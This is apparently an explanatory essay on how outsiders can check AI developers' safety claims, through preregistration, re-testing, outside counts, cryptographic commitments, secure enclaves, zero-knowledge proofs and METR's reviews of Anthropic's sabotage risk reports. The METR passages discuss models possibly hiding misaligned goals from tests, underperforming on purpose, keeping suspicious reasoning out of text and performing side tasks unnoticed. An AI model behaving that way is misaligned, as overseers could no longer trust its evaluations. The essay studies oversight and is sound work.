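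To test this, the researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, models had to pick out AI-written peer reviews from a set written in 2020, before AI writing tools were widely available, so presumably none were AI-written. The researchers tried 11 set-ups on 20 models from four companies. When a set-up produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in about 73% of cases. In the preregistered part of the experiment, this happened in six of seven cases.

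A developer could apply the idea by registering its tests before it finishes training a model. The protection would probably be weaker, because the developer could adjust its tests on early snapshots that closely resemble the final version. Thomas and colleagues found a success rate of at least 50% even when all the models came from one company, but successive snapshots of a single model are more alike than those models are.

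The problem is worse in experiments on language models, because running an extra version takes seconds, costs pennies and often leaves no trace in the published work (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). An extra version with human volunteers takes weeks and a budget. Vaccaro simulated *anchoring*, the tendency to let an irrelevant number sway an estimate, with 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect.

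Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to register both their final plan and how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Standard benchmarks allow less of this kind of search because their questions and scoring are fixed. Developers have more freedom when they write their own scenarios, as they often do to test whether a model will deceive people or help with an attack.

A drug company wants a positive result, so a rise in null results after trial registration suggests the rules may be working. But a developer testing for dangerous abilities usually wants a null result, and it could get one by planning a weak test and following the plan faithfully. The plan constrains the developer only if it also specifies how testers will try to draw out the ability and what result will count as dangerous.

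An outsider who has the model and the test questions can repeat many AI tests in hours, whereas repeating a large heart trial takes years. Outsiders should therefore find errors in published AI methods sooner than errors in medical ones, at least while the model remains available.

Preregistration is not yet common in AI research. *Reproducibility* (2025), a paper on AI governance, notes that AI publication venues do not require it and argues that they should. It also cites a survey in which researchers from other fields recommended preregistration but said that it could add stress and make projects longer. A developer trying to release a model before a competitor has a strong incentive to avoid the delay.

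### Publishing the evidence itself

In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI models misbehaved, people in the industry were discussing how outsiders might verify companies' safety commitments. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that this discussion was premature. Her concern is the risk that people lose control of powerful AI systems. Companies' statements about this risk are "far too high-level and imprecise" for anyone to prove or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Models do well on some tests of this, but that may be only because their training taught them to pass.

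Precise wording alone won't make every claim testable. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to collect 178 candidate statements from model documentation, and three researchers then judged which were claims about safety, keeping 56. The software was meant to collect too much, so the low share is weak evidence about the documents. But the researchers then had to set aside any claims that couldn't be tested by prompting the model. A claim about a company's internal monitoring, for example, needs another kind of evidence.

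Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and to publish as much as possible of the basis for their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge whether the conclusions followed. A reader who sees only "low risk" has to trust both the developer's honesty and its judgement, and honest experts can disagree on a question this unsettled.

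Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the method. First, companies could copy one another's safety methods. They now learn about rivals mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately is legally and socially awkward, but those documents are rarely detailed enough to follow. Copying would also test the original claims, because a competitor has its own models and a strong incentive to notice if a method fails. Second, scientists outside the companies could join the debate, and they have less to gain from fast development than the companies' employees do. Third, readers could tell which outside investigators were competent and which were too friendly to the company they examined.

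Even supporters of publishing methods may leave parts out. METR included an appendix on methods in its report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, but withheld its prompts and code. Cotra believes that a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as Cotra can. That may be right, but readers can't be sure without seeing the prompts. Cotra offers an argument rather than measurements, and Cotra's employer carries out such investigations. But the medical evidence supports Cotra's central point, because the FDA and Carlisle both relied on raw data to find what the articles had concealed.

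Cotra's position also conflicts slightly with fixing thresholds in advance. If nobody knows yet which measurements matter, a precise threshold may seem more rigorous than it is. A developer can reduce this problem by publishing its observations along with the threshold, so readers who reject the threshold can still use the observations.

### Objections

Most of the faults in developers' disclosures fall short of invention. A company that would never forge a transcript may well publish the best of 27 scores or skip an inconvenient test, and stating the method makes it harder to do either without lying outright. If a system card states that the company ran two trials, an employee who knows of a third can point to a specific falsehood, which they couldn't do if the card left out the number of trials. Stating the method is less useful against a company willing to invent a score, because the company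 could also invent the procedure behind it, and the zombie trials suggest that a convincing description is easy to produce.

Another worry is that models will be trained on published tests, which is a good reason to keep most of the questions private. This risk doesn't justify withholding the number of attempts, the scoring rules or the threshold, because knowing those doesn't help a model answer a question. Secrecy also can't stop a developer from training for its own tests, since it already has them. Descriptions of deception tests are harder to publish safely, because a later model that has read about the scenario may recognise it. A developer could publish such a description after it has stopped using the scenario, and let an outside reviewer see it in the meantime.

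Published details can also help attackers or competitors. METR's report shows that investigators can leave out prompts and code and still publish most of their reasoning. Cotra sees it as an advantage if competitors learn how to train or monitor a model more safely. A developer might disagree if it spent heavily on the method and its safety record helps it win customers.

Companies may also follow a checklist and do nothing more. Evidence from animal research supports this objection. In 2010 scientists introduced the ARRIVE guidelines, a list of what to report about an animal experiment. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found that 18 of 250 studies from 2018 stated that they complied, but none came close to full compliance. Three of the articles came with a completed checklist, but the answers didn't match the text. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* compared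 2015 articles in journals that supported the guidelines with those in journals that didn't, and found no significant difference in the number of items fully reported.

Mandatory reporting sometimes works better than voluntary reporting. When ten *Nature* journals required authors to complete a checklist, the quality of reporting improved relative to similar journals. Companies can lose interest when reporting is voluntary. Bommasani and colleagues report that new voluntary transparency reporting by large social media platforms declined steeply after 2021, and that X stopped updating its reports. They also mention a concern that reporting takes up money and staff that a company could have used to reduce risks. A short list of questions whose answers are checked may therefore achieve more than a long, unchecked one.

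### Who uses the result

Published information also has little effect if nobody reads it. Anyone could request the FDA's reviews of older antidepressants under freedom of information law, and Turner and colleagues obtained paper copies from people who had done so. Doctors could have learned from the same reviews that half of the trials had failed, but they mostly read journals.

A few skilled readers can check AI disclosures on behalf of everyone else, as five researchers did for antidepressants by comparing the two sets of results. This works only if their findings reach the people who rely on the original claims, which doesn't always happen. Of COMPare's 58 correction letters, 35 never appeared in the journals that had published the trials.

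Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, argue that companies should begin by asking who will read a report and what decision it will help them make. Investors need to know how AI affects a company's finances, governments need to know how it affects society, advocacy groups look for effects on people's rights, and safety researchers need technical evidence. One document is unlikely to serve them all. Allison-Hope and Wallace want reports to focus on *material* information, meaning facts that could affect the main readers' decisions. A table of benchmark scores may be material to a customer choosing a model but mean very little to a policymaker.

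Like NTIA, Wallace and Allison-Hope recommend regular, standardized reports. Their advice draws on decades of work on sustainability reports, not on a study of whether AI disclosures written this way lead to better decisions. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a non-profit that has drafted its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it, so both have an interest in the subject.

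They think high-level information, such as where a company's main risks lie and who is responsible for them, is more likely to be material than accounts of its programmes and practices. Cotra wants far more technical detail. A developer can meet both demands by writing a short summary for each audience and linking every summary to the same figures and methods. If it instead writes a separate report for each audience, with its own choice of figures, it can give investors and regulators different accounts, as happened with the antidepressants.

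## Checks that do not rely on the developer's word

An outsider can sometimes check a published figure without the developer's help. If the model is public, anyone can repeat the test. If another organisation has counted the same events, a reader can compare the two counts. Cryptographic proofs require the developer's cooperation but less trust in its honesty, because a proof of a false statement would be practically impossible to produce.

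### Re-testing a released model

Government institutes, universities, customers, competitors and test makers re-test models. They have the most freedom with an *open-weight* model, because its developer publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model, and others can run it on their own computers. Testers of a closed model have to send their questions through the developer's service and can't see what runs behind it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without customers noticing, such as substituting a smaller model or storing the weights less precisely. A model's behaviour can also change under the same version name, so Vaccaro encourages researchers to keep complete logs of what they sent and received.

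In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an open-weight Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI ran the model on rented processors with the settings DeepSeek recommended. To check its setup, it ran GPQA-Diamond, a public test of difficult science questions, and reproduced DeepSeek's result. It then ran nine tests in five fields, from a set it had committed to in advance. Two of the nine, ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, use questions that are not public. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and in PortBench a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

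| Test | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32% | 46% |
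| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% |

The two models score within five points of each other on the first six tests. Opus 4.6 leads by 14 to 17 points on the last three, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. DeepSeek's figures could therefore be accurate and still give too favourable a picture. DeepSeek may have trained its model on questions like those in the public tests, or the model may be weaker at the other tasks. The scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

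The eight-month gap also depends on how CAISI combined the scores. It estimated an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task, and assumed that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI then converted the abilities to a scale on which a 200-point lead triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so DeepSeek's model should succeed about a quarter of the time on tasks that Opus solves half the time. The size of this gap depends on how the five fields are weighted. CAISI weighted them equally, so the hacking test, for which it estimated DeepSeek's score from a subset of the tasks, counted as much as the three mathematics tests together.

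Outside testers can have interests of their own. CAISI belongs to the US government, which regards China as a rival in AI. When CAISI announced the results of an earlier test of DeepSeek, it also drew attention to the "rapid rise in the global use" of Chinese models. Because CAISI chose its tests in advance, it couldn't drop the ones DeepSeek did well on. But it could still have chosen tests it expected to favour American models, and outsiders can't examine PortBench's questions.

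Honest testers often get different scores for the same model. They may have tested different versions or allowed different amounts of reasoning. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, its software and its limit on how much text the model may process. A developer also knows its model well and may get better performance from it. Filters can also affect scores. Because of the filters on Claude Fable 5, outsiders who test it get some of their answers from Opus 4.8, while Anthropic can test the model without them.

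Chance alone can produce a noticeable difference. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. The difference between two runs with identical settings then has a standard deviation of

100 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 100) ≈ 5.7 points,

so about a third of such pairs will differ by more than five points. Real models get some questions right almost every time and others almost never, which makes the variation smaller. A tester who finds a lower score should therefore first try to reproduce the developer's result with the developer's settings, as CAISI did, and then change one setting at a time.

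Re-testing is least common for the tests that take the most work to repeat. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on tests in which models carry out tasks on their own, compared with 0.8% of results on safety tests. Many of a developer's statements can't be checked by re-testing at all. An outsider can't learn from a model's answers how many people reviewed its training data, how the developer uses the model internally, or how many incidents staff have found. Outsiders also can't re-test a model that the developer hasn't released.

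### The child-protection audit

Some of what developers publish can be checked against another organisation's records. US law doesn't require internet companies to search for child sexual abuse material, but they must report any they become aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house. NCMEC passes the reports to the police and publishes how many it received from each company. Some companies also publish how many they sent, so the two figures should match.

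Grimm (2024), in *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, checked whether they did. Of the 16 organisations in the study, seven had published their report counts for at least one full year. Grimm compared these with NCMEC's annual figures for 2019 to 2023, which gave 27 pairs. If *N* is NCMEC's count and *C* the company's, the percentage difference is

100 × (*N* − *C*) / ((*N* + *C*)/2).

A positive difference means the company published the lower figure. Before analysing the data, Grimm decided that differences should be below about 1%, allowing for software faults and other small errors.

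| Company | Years compared | Difference from NCMEC's count |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 5 | None in four years; under 5% in 2023 |
| Google | 4 | −0.2% to +0.6% |
| Microsoft | 4 | −0.05% to +1.1% |
| Snap | 2 | +0.1% and +3.1% |
| Amazon | 4 | −0.04% to +4.5% |
| Pinterest | 4 | −16.1% in 2021; otherwise 0 to +4.0% |
| Aylo (Pornhub) | 4 | +104.1% in 2020; otherwise +0.8% to +4.8% |

Grimm judged all seven companies reasonably accurate because 25 of the 27 differences were below 5%, although at least ten exceeded the original 1% limit. Grimm acknowledges that the differences were larger than planned. The judgement is reasonable, but it is more lenient than the original limit.

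Pornhub had the largest difference. For 2020, it published 4,171 reports and NCMEC counted 13,229, but this did not reveal any concealment. Pornhub explained that it had sent the same reports several times "in an abundance of caution" and had told NCMEC about the duplicates. Grimm found no other company that had acknowledged and explained such a discrepancy. In 2021, Pinterest published 2,684 reports, 401 more than NCMEC counted, so it can't have been trying to make the number look small.

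The smaller differences mostly favoured the companies, whose figure was lower in 16 pairs, higher in five and identical in six. If errors were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 16 out of 21 going in the companies' favour would be 1.3%. But the pairs are not independent, because a company that undercounts one year may well do so the next. Averaged by company, the difference went the same way for six of the seven, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. Grimm suspects that companies are under pressure to make their platforms look safe. Duplicate reports, like Pornhub's, would also push the difference in this direction without anyone intending it. Without the two outliers, the average difference was only 1.2%.

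Meta filed 85% of all reports in 2023 but doesn't publish how many it sends, so Grimm couldn't include it in this comparison and instead compared successive versions of Meta's own statistics. Each quarter, Meta published a file that included its figures for earlier quarters. Those older figures should have changed only if Meta had corrected them. In seven consecutive files, an average of 3.6% of them had changed, with no apparent pattern or explanation. The accounting firm Ernst & Young had reviewed Meta's controls for one of those quarters and judged them effective, although 27 of 2,192 entries had changed in that quarter's file. Grimm, who used to work for Meta and has accused it of inflating its advertising figures, concluded that the review wasn't thorough enough. TikTok's data files weren't detailed enough to work out how many videos it had removed for child sexual abuse.

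An outside count can reveal a misleading label. A Discord chart labelled as reports to NCMEC actually showed the number of accounts Discord had reported, as the text below it explained. Grimm noticed because the figures were only 34% to 83% of NCMEC's own counts. Of the 16 organisations, seven passed, three had published problematic data, five had published nothing relevant, and X had published too little to assess.

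A match between a company's count and NCMEC's can't show how much child sexual abuse material the company failed to find, because NCMEC counts only what companies report. Apple, which does not scan for this material, filed 267 reports in 2023, while Meta filed more than 30 million. Those figures don't show how much of it was on Apple's services.

### Second records for AI

OpenAI's child-protection figures could be checked in the same way. OpenAI counted 75,027 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2025, and its *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 for the first half of 2026. Someone could add OpenAI's two half-year figures for 2025 and compare the total with NCMEC's count for that year. They would first need to check whether NCMEC counts follow-up reports the same way, since OpenAI includes them. The comparison would not explain the increase, which could reflect more abuse, more users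 or better detection.

NCMEC's figures include some information about training data. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI. More than 1.1 million of these came from Amazon AI Services and concerned suspected abuse material in AI training data. The Amazon reports gave police nothing to act on, so the total does not mean there were 1.5 million cases of people using AI to abuse children.

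The outside record also has problems. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* points out that companies mean different things when they tick the "Generative AI" box on the reporting form. NCMEC's *The work never stops* says that for more than 133,000 reports in 2025, the clearing house could not tell how AI had been involved.

Other organisations have records that could be used to check some further disclosures by AI developers:

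| Developer's statement | Who else has a record | What that record can't show |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power it used | The cloud company that rented out the processors | What the developer used them for |
| How much electricity it used | The electricity supplier or data-centre owner | Which model used it |
| How many incidents it had | Victims, courts, news databases | Incidents that nobody outside noticed |
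| How much it earned and spent | Customers, suppliers, banks | Whether safety spending achieved anything |

Most of these records are private, unlike NCMEC's. The organisations that hold them may also have a financial interest in the developer. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, which rents computing power from them. A comparison is most convincing when the other organisation counted the same thing over the same period and gains nothing from agreeing with the developer.

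### Committing to a test plan and its results

No second organisation records what a developer planned before a test. A developer can create such evidence itself with a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different code. If *H* is the hash function and *P* the test plan, the developer can proceed as follows:

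1. It picks a long random number *r*, computes *c* = *H*(*r*, *P*) and publishes *c*.
2. It runs the test.
3. It collects the transcripts and scores in a file *R*, picks another random number *s*, and publishes *d* = *H*(*s*, *c*, *R*). Including *c* ties the results to the plan.
4. When secrecy is no longer necessary, it publishes *P*, *R* and both random numbers, and anyone can recompute the codes.

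The random numbers stop readers from guessing the contents. Without them, if *R* contained only a score from 0.0 to 100.0, a reader could hash all 1,001 possible scores and see which one matched.

To cheat, the developer would need two different plans with the same code, so that it could reveal whichever suited the results. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, finding such a pair by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A computer that made 10²⁰ attempts per second would need about 100 billion years. Computing the code for one plan takes a fraction of a second.

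Researchers already use this method for AI tests. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) saved its rules in a version-control system, which gives every version a hash, a code computed from its contents. The main run started 18 seconds later, and the results file recorded the hash of the rules used. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) used software that recomputed the plan's hash whenever someone changed the project and compared it with the stored one. This catches accidental changes, but a researcher who controls the project could change both the plan and the stored hash. Someone outside the project therefore has to keep a copy of the hash and record when it arrived.

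Anthropic publishes hashes of its descriptions of security flaws that its models have found in other people's software. It can't safely publish the descriptions until someone has fixed the flaws, but it can then use the hashes to prove that it already had the descriptions when it published the hashes. The "date committed" in its list comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash, so outsiders can be sure only that the description existed when the hash first appeared in public.

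Dated plans also can't show what researchers had seen before they made later decisions. For *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026), researchers stored their plan with an independent archive before the experiment. They had intended to evaluate no models until all sixty were ready, but their software evaluated each one as it finished. As a result, they saw results before correcting a figure in their records and reaching their verdict. The archived plan was intact, and readers know about the lapse because the researchers disclosed it.

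### Logs that can only grow

A developer could publish its codes on its own website and later delete the awkward ones. *Append-only* logs make such deletions detectable. Hicks (2023), in *SoK*, describes how these logs work. Most use a *Merkle tree*, which combines many hashes into one. The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single code, the root, remains. For four entries with hashes *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the root is

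*H*(*H*(*a*, *b*), *H*(*c*, *d*)).

Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that entry *a* is in the log, the operator supplies *b* and *H*(*c*, *d*), which a reader can combine with *a* to recompute the root. The number of codes required grows very slowly with the size of the log. For about a million entries, a proof needs 20 codes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A similar proof shows that a new root still covers every entry under the old one.

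Websites have used such a system, Certificate Transparency, for years. It logs the digital certificates that browsers rely on to confirm a site's identity. A log's operator could show different versions of the log to different people, but it has to sign the root of each version, so two conflicting roots are evidence against it. This works only if people compare the roots they received.

A log of AI tests would let outsiders see that a developer had committed to 20 plans and revealed the results of only five. It wouldn't show whether an entry was true when added, or whether the developer had run other tests without logging them. Hicks adds that publishing information does not by itself hold anyone to account, and cites a study of English local councils which found that replacing formal audits with published data weakened accountability.

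### Attestation by secure hardware

A commitment fixes the plan and results but doesn't show that the developer ran the test. A computer with a *secure enclave* can supply evidence that it did. The enclave is a sealed-off part of the computer whose memory even the owner can't normally read or change. The hardware holds a secret signing key and can sign a statement, called an *attestation*, about which software is running in the enclave.

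Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to test a model without showing the model to the tester or the questions to the developer. The procedure has five steps:

1. The tester and a regulator agree on the test questions and the scoring software.
2. The enclave starts from publicly available software and creates an encryption key. Its attestation lets both sides check that the key belongs to an enclave running that software.
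3. The developer encrypts its model for the enclave, and the tester does the same with the questions and scoring software.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score.
5. It signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring software, and publishes the statement in a log.

A second enclave can later run the model for customers. It checks that the model has the same hash as the tested model, so a developer can't get a good score with one model and sell another under the same name.

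The researchers tried this with Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model from Meta, on three tests of 500 questions each. Their enclaves had limited memory and no graphics processors, the chips that normally run such models, so the researchers had to store the weights less precisely.

| | Enclave | Ordinary graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
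| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 58.9% |

Processing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the graphics processor. The enclave cost 48 times as much, mostly because its processor was slow. The same work cost $2.61 on a computer with neither an enclave nor a graphics processor, so the enclave itself roughly doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using graphics processors with built-in enclaves could cost as little as five times the normal price. The largest models need several graphics processors, however, and at the time such an enclave couldn't span more than one.

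The attested score in this experiment belongs to the less precise version of the model, and the MMLU result shows that the difference in precision can matter. The enclave can attest that it made this version from the original, but not that the two behave alike. People also have to trust the hardware maker, here Amazon, and attackers have found ways to break into several kinds of enclave. Running the test on hardware from several makers would make the score harder to fake, but breaking into any one of the enclaves could expose the model or the questions.

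### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* can remove the need to trust the hardware maker. It proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. To prove a test score without revealing the model's weights, the developer publishes a commitment to the weights and proves a statement such as "a model with these committed weights answers these questions, and 88% of the answers match the key."

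Such proofs are practical because checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose someone claims that multiplying the matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. To check this, a reader can pick a random list of numbers *v* and test whether

*A*(*Bv*) = *Cv*.

If all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime *p*, a wrong *C* passes with probability at most 1/*p*. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the check needs about 1/1,400 as many multiplications as recomputing *AB*. Zero-knowledge systems apply related checks to numbers that the developer has committed to and hidden.

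*VRMaaS* (2026) cites zkCNN, a 2021 system that could prove the accuracy of a convolutional neural network, a type of model often used to recognise images. Language models are much larger. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof for Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion weights. The proof was 183 kilobytes, and a reader could check it in 2.36 seconds. If every question in a 1,000-question test needed one such proof, one machine would take about four and a half days to produce them all.

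Researchers have since sped up the process in several ways, usually by giving something up. *Towards Verifiable AI* proposes recording the whole calculation in a Merkle tree and revealing only the values along one path through the model. Committing to the calculation takes 5.8 milliseconds, but the reader checks only a small part of it, and the proof reveals some of the weights. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, which lets many machines work at once. Each layer's proof is only a few kilobytes.

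Most earlier systems prove a calculation done in whole numbers, but commercial models use decimal fractions with rounding. As in the enclave experiment, the proof therefore covers a slightly different model from the one customers use. Song's FlashProve-Next, from November 2026, works with the commercial version and checks a random sample of the calculation. It took 450 seconds on a graphics processor to produce a proof for a response from a small model with 0.6 billion weights. Song has not yet fully proved that this faster version of the system keeps the model secret.

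Random checks catch only large amounts of cheating. If a fraction *f* of the work is wrong, the chance that *k* random checks all miss it is (1 − *f*)ᵏ. Song's strictest mode assumes that a cheating provider may try up to 2⁶⁴ times. To catch a provider that falsifies half of the work, it makes 105 checks of each kind, which leaves a chance of at most

2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹,

or less than one in a trillion. But at this setting a provider could skip just under half of the calculation every time and still pass. Lowering the limit to a tenth takes 691 checks of each kind and makes the proof about 6.6 times as expensive. The system also covers only single responses. Proving a test score would require a proof for every answer and another for the scoring, which is harder if the model uses tools or runs programs during the test.

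Similar proofs may eventually cover training, which re-testing a model cannot check. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models. Its published times are sums of the times measured for separate operations on artificial data, not the time for a complete training run.

### Valid proofs of a selective record

A developer could honestly prove that its model scored badly on a test of biological weapons knowledge, even if the score was meaningless because the testers had done too little to draw out what the model knew. The hashes would match and the enclave would have run exactly the agreed software. Deciding whether a low score is reassuring takes someone who understands biology and how people use models, and who has seen at least a sample of the questions. Neither an attestation nor a zero-knowledge proof has to reveal those questions.

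A developer could also run 20 tests, obtain a valid proof for each and publish only the best five. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly showing success, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one false success. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a proposal for checking claims that AI systems have made scientific discoveries, limits this risk by setting a total allowance for such errors in advance. Every confirmatory test that begins uses up part of the allowance, and the developer doesn't get that part back by abandoning the test. If 20 tests share an allowance of 5% equally, each can have only a 0.25% chance of a false success.

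This works only if someone notices when each test begins. An enclave could log every start automatically, but the developer has its own copy of the weights and can try the test first on an ordinary machine. The cloud company's bill would show that the machine was busy, but not what it was running. To find an unlogged test, an outsider would need to see the developer's internal records or talk to the people who ran it.

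## Reviewers with access inside the company

Finding a test that a developer ran but never logged requires reading the company's internal records or questioning its staff. A few developers now let outsiders do some of this. METR, the non-profit that assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, has described several such reviews in detail. It used to avoid calling this work auditing. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under confidentiality agreements, that did not provide meaningful oversight.

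### What METR read and asked

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of *sabotage*, meaning misaligned acts that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full draft, with its proposed redactions marked. It then shared a critical review by its own staff, samples of data from its behaviour tests, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 was below a danger threshold. METR could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel and talk to Apollo Research about its tests of an early version of Opus 4.

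METR also asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions on which METR's judgement would depend. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability. Another was that nobody had seen it underperform on purpose during training, and a third was that METR's access was good enough to get the model's best performance. METR published these assumptions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

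Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they act, and reviewers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training has penalised suspicious-looking reasoning, the model may have learned to keep such thoughts out of the text. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reader of the published report would have had no reason to ask about this pressure, and Anthropic might not have looked again without METR's question.

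METR had to accept other answers on trust. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Anthropic also said that no employee had reported a breach of its safety policy related to sabotage, and METR passed this on as the company's statement.

METR tried to check the ten answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could also contact other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed one person, whose account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the company's. One interview is weak evidence. If one in five of the relevant employees knew something that contradicted the answers and would have said so, a single interview would have a 20% chance of revealing it, and ten interviews would have an 89% chance.

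### Four tests for a redaction

A reviewer who has seen the full report can tell the public whether the missing passages matter. METR judged Anthropic's redactions on four criteria:

- *Scope*: what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- *Justification*: whether METR agreed with the reasons the company gave in public.
- *Balance*: whether the redactions weighed the company's legitimate interests fairly against the public's interest in knowing.
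- *Materiality*: whether any removed passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

In 2025 the redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models, how the models differ from one another, and the state of its internal research. METR thought them reasonable and confirmed that the public version marked each one where it occurred. It considered only one set of redactions material, those on how far Opus 4 and 4.1 could differ in ability from the models before them. METR asked for a summary of these passages, and Anthropic added some information on the subject to the public version.

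METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, covers a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, which has five redactions. Anthropic labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR wrote that the safety label should also have mentioned the company's operational security, and thought that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. The redacted information had little influence on METR's conclusions.

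These criteria work for passages that a company has cut from a finished document, but not for facts that it never included. Anthropic privately told METR things that did not appear in the Opus 4.6 report, and METR did not assess whether each of them should have appeared. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a later Anthropic report had no specific redactions for METR to judge. A reviewer's approval of redactions is therefore only limited evidence that a report is complete.

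### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in all three reviews, but it was increasingly critical of the evidence. Its published 2025 review listed three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in an earlier version, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of them. METR's main objection was that a model might act on bad goals almost by instinct, without writing anything down. It might also recognise tests this way, in which case its good behaviour in them would be weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed.

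By March 2026, METR was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. It also objected to how Anthropic had estimated the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether, within three months, the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher. Three originally said this was likely and two said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, which left no one in the survey who believed it. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, though it could not tell how much.

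Anthropic's private answers raised METR's confidence in some ways and lowered it in others. METR dropped or downgraded some issues after Anthropic explained what it had done. Anthropic also disclosed that one experiment, on whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

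In May 2026 METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's risk reporting, on the danger that a model could automate research and development. This time it found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion from Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field. In March it had also drawn some of its confidence from the weeks in which the public had used Opus 4.6 without a major incident.

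That is reasonable evidence about the model, but it became available only after the release, so it can't have justified the decision to release. A reader who sees only that METR "agrees" with Anthropic could easily miss the timing.

When a company corrects its report after a review of the draft, the published report is better, but readers don't see how weak the first version was. METR dealt with this in March and May 2026 by publishing reviews of both the original and the revised version. In May it recommended the review of the original.

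### Six days at OpenAI

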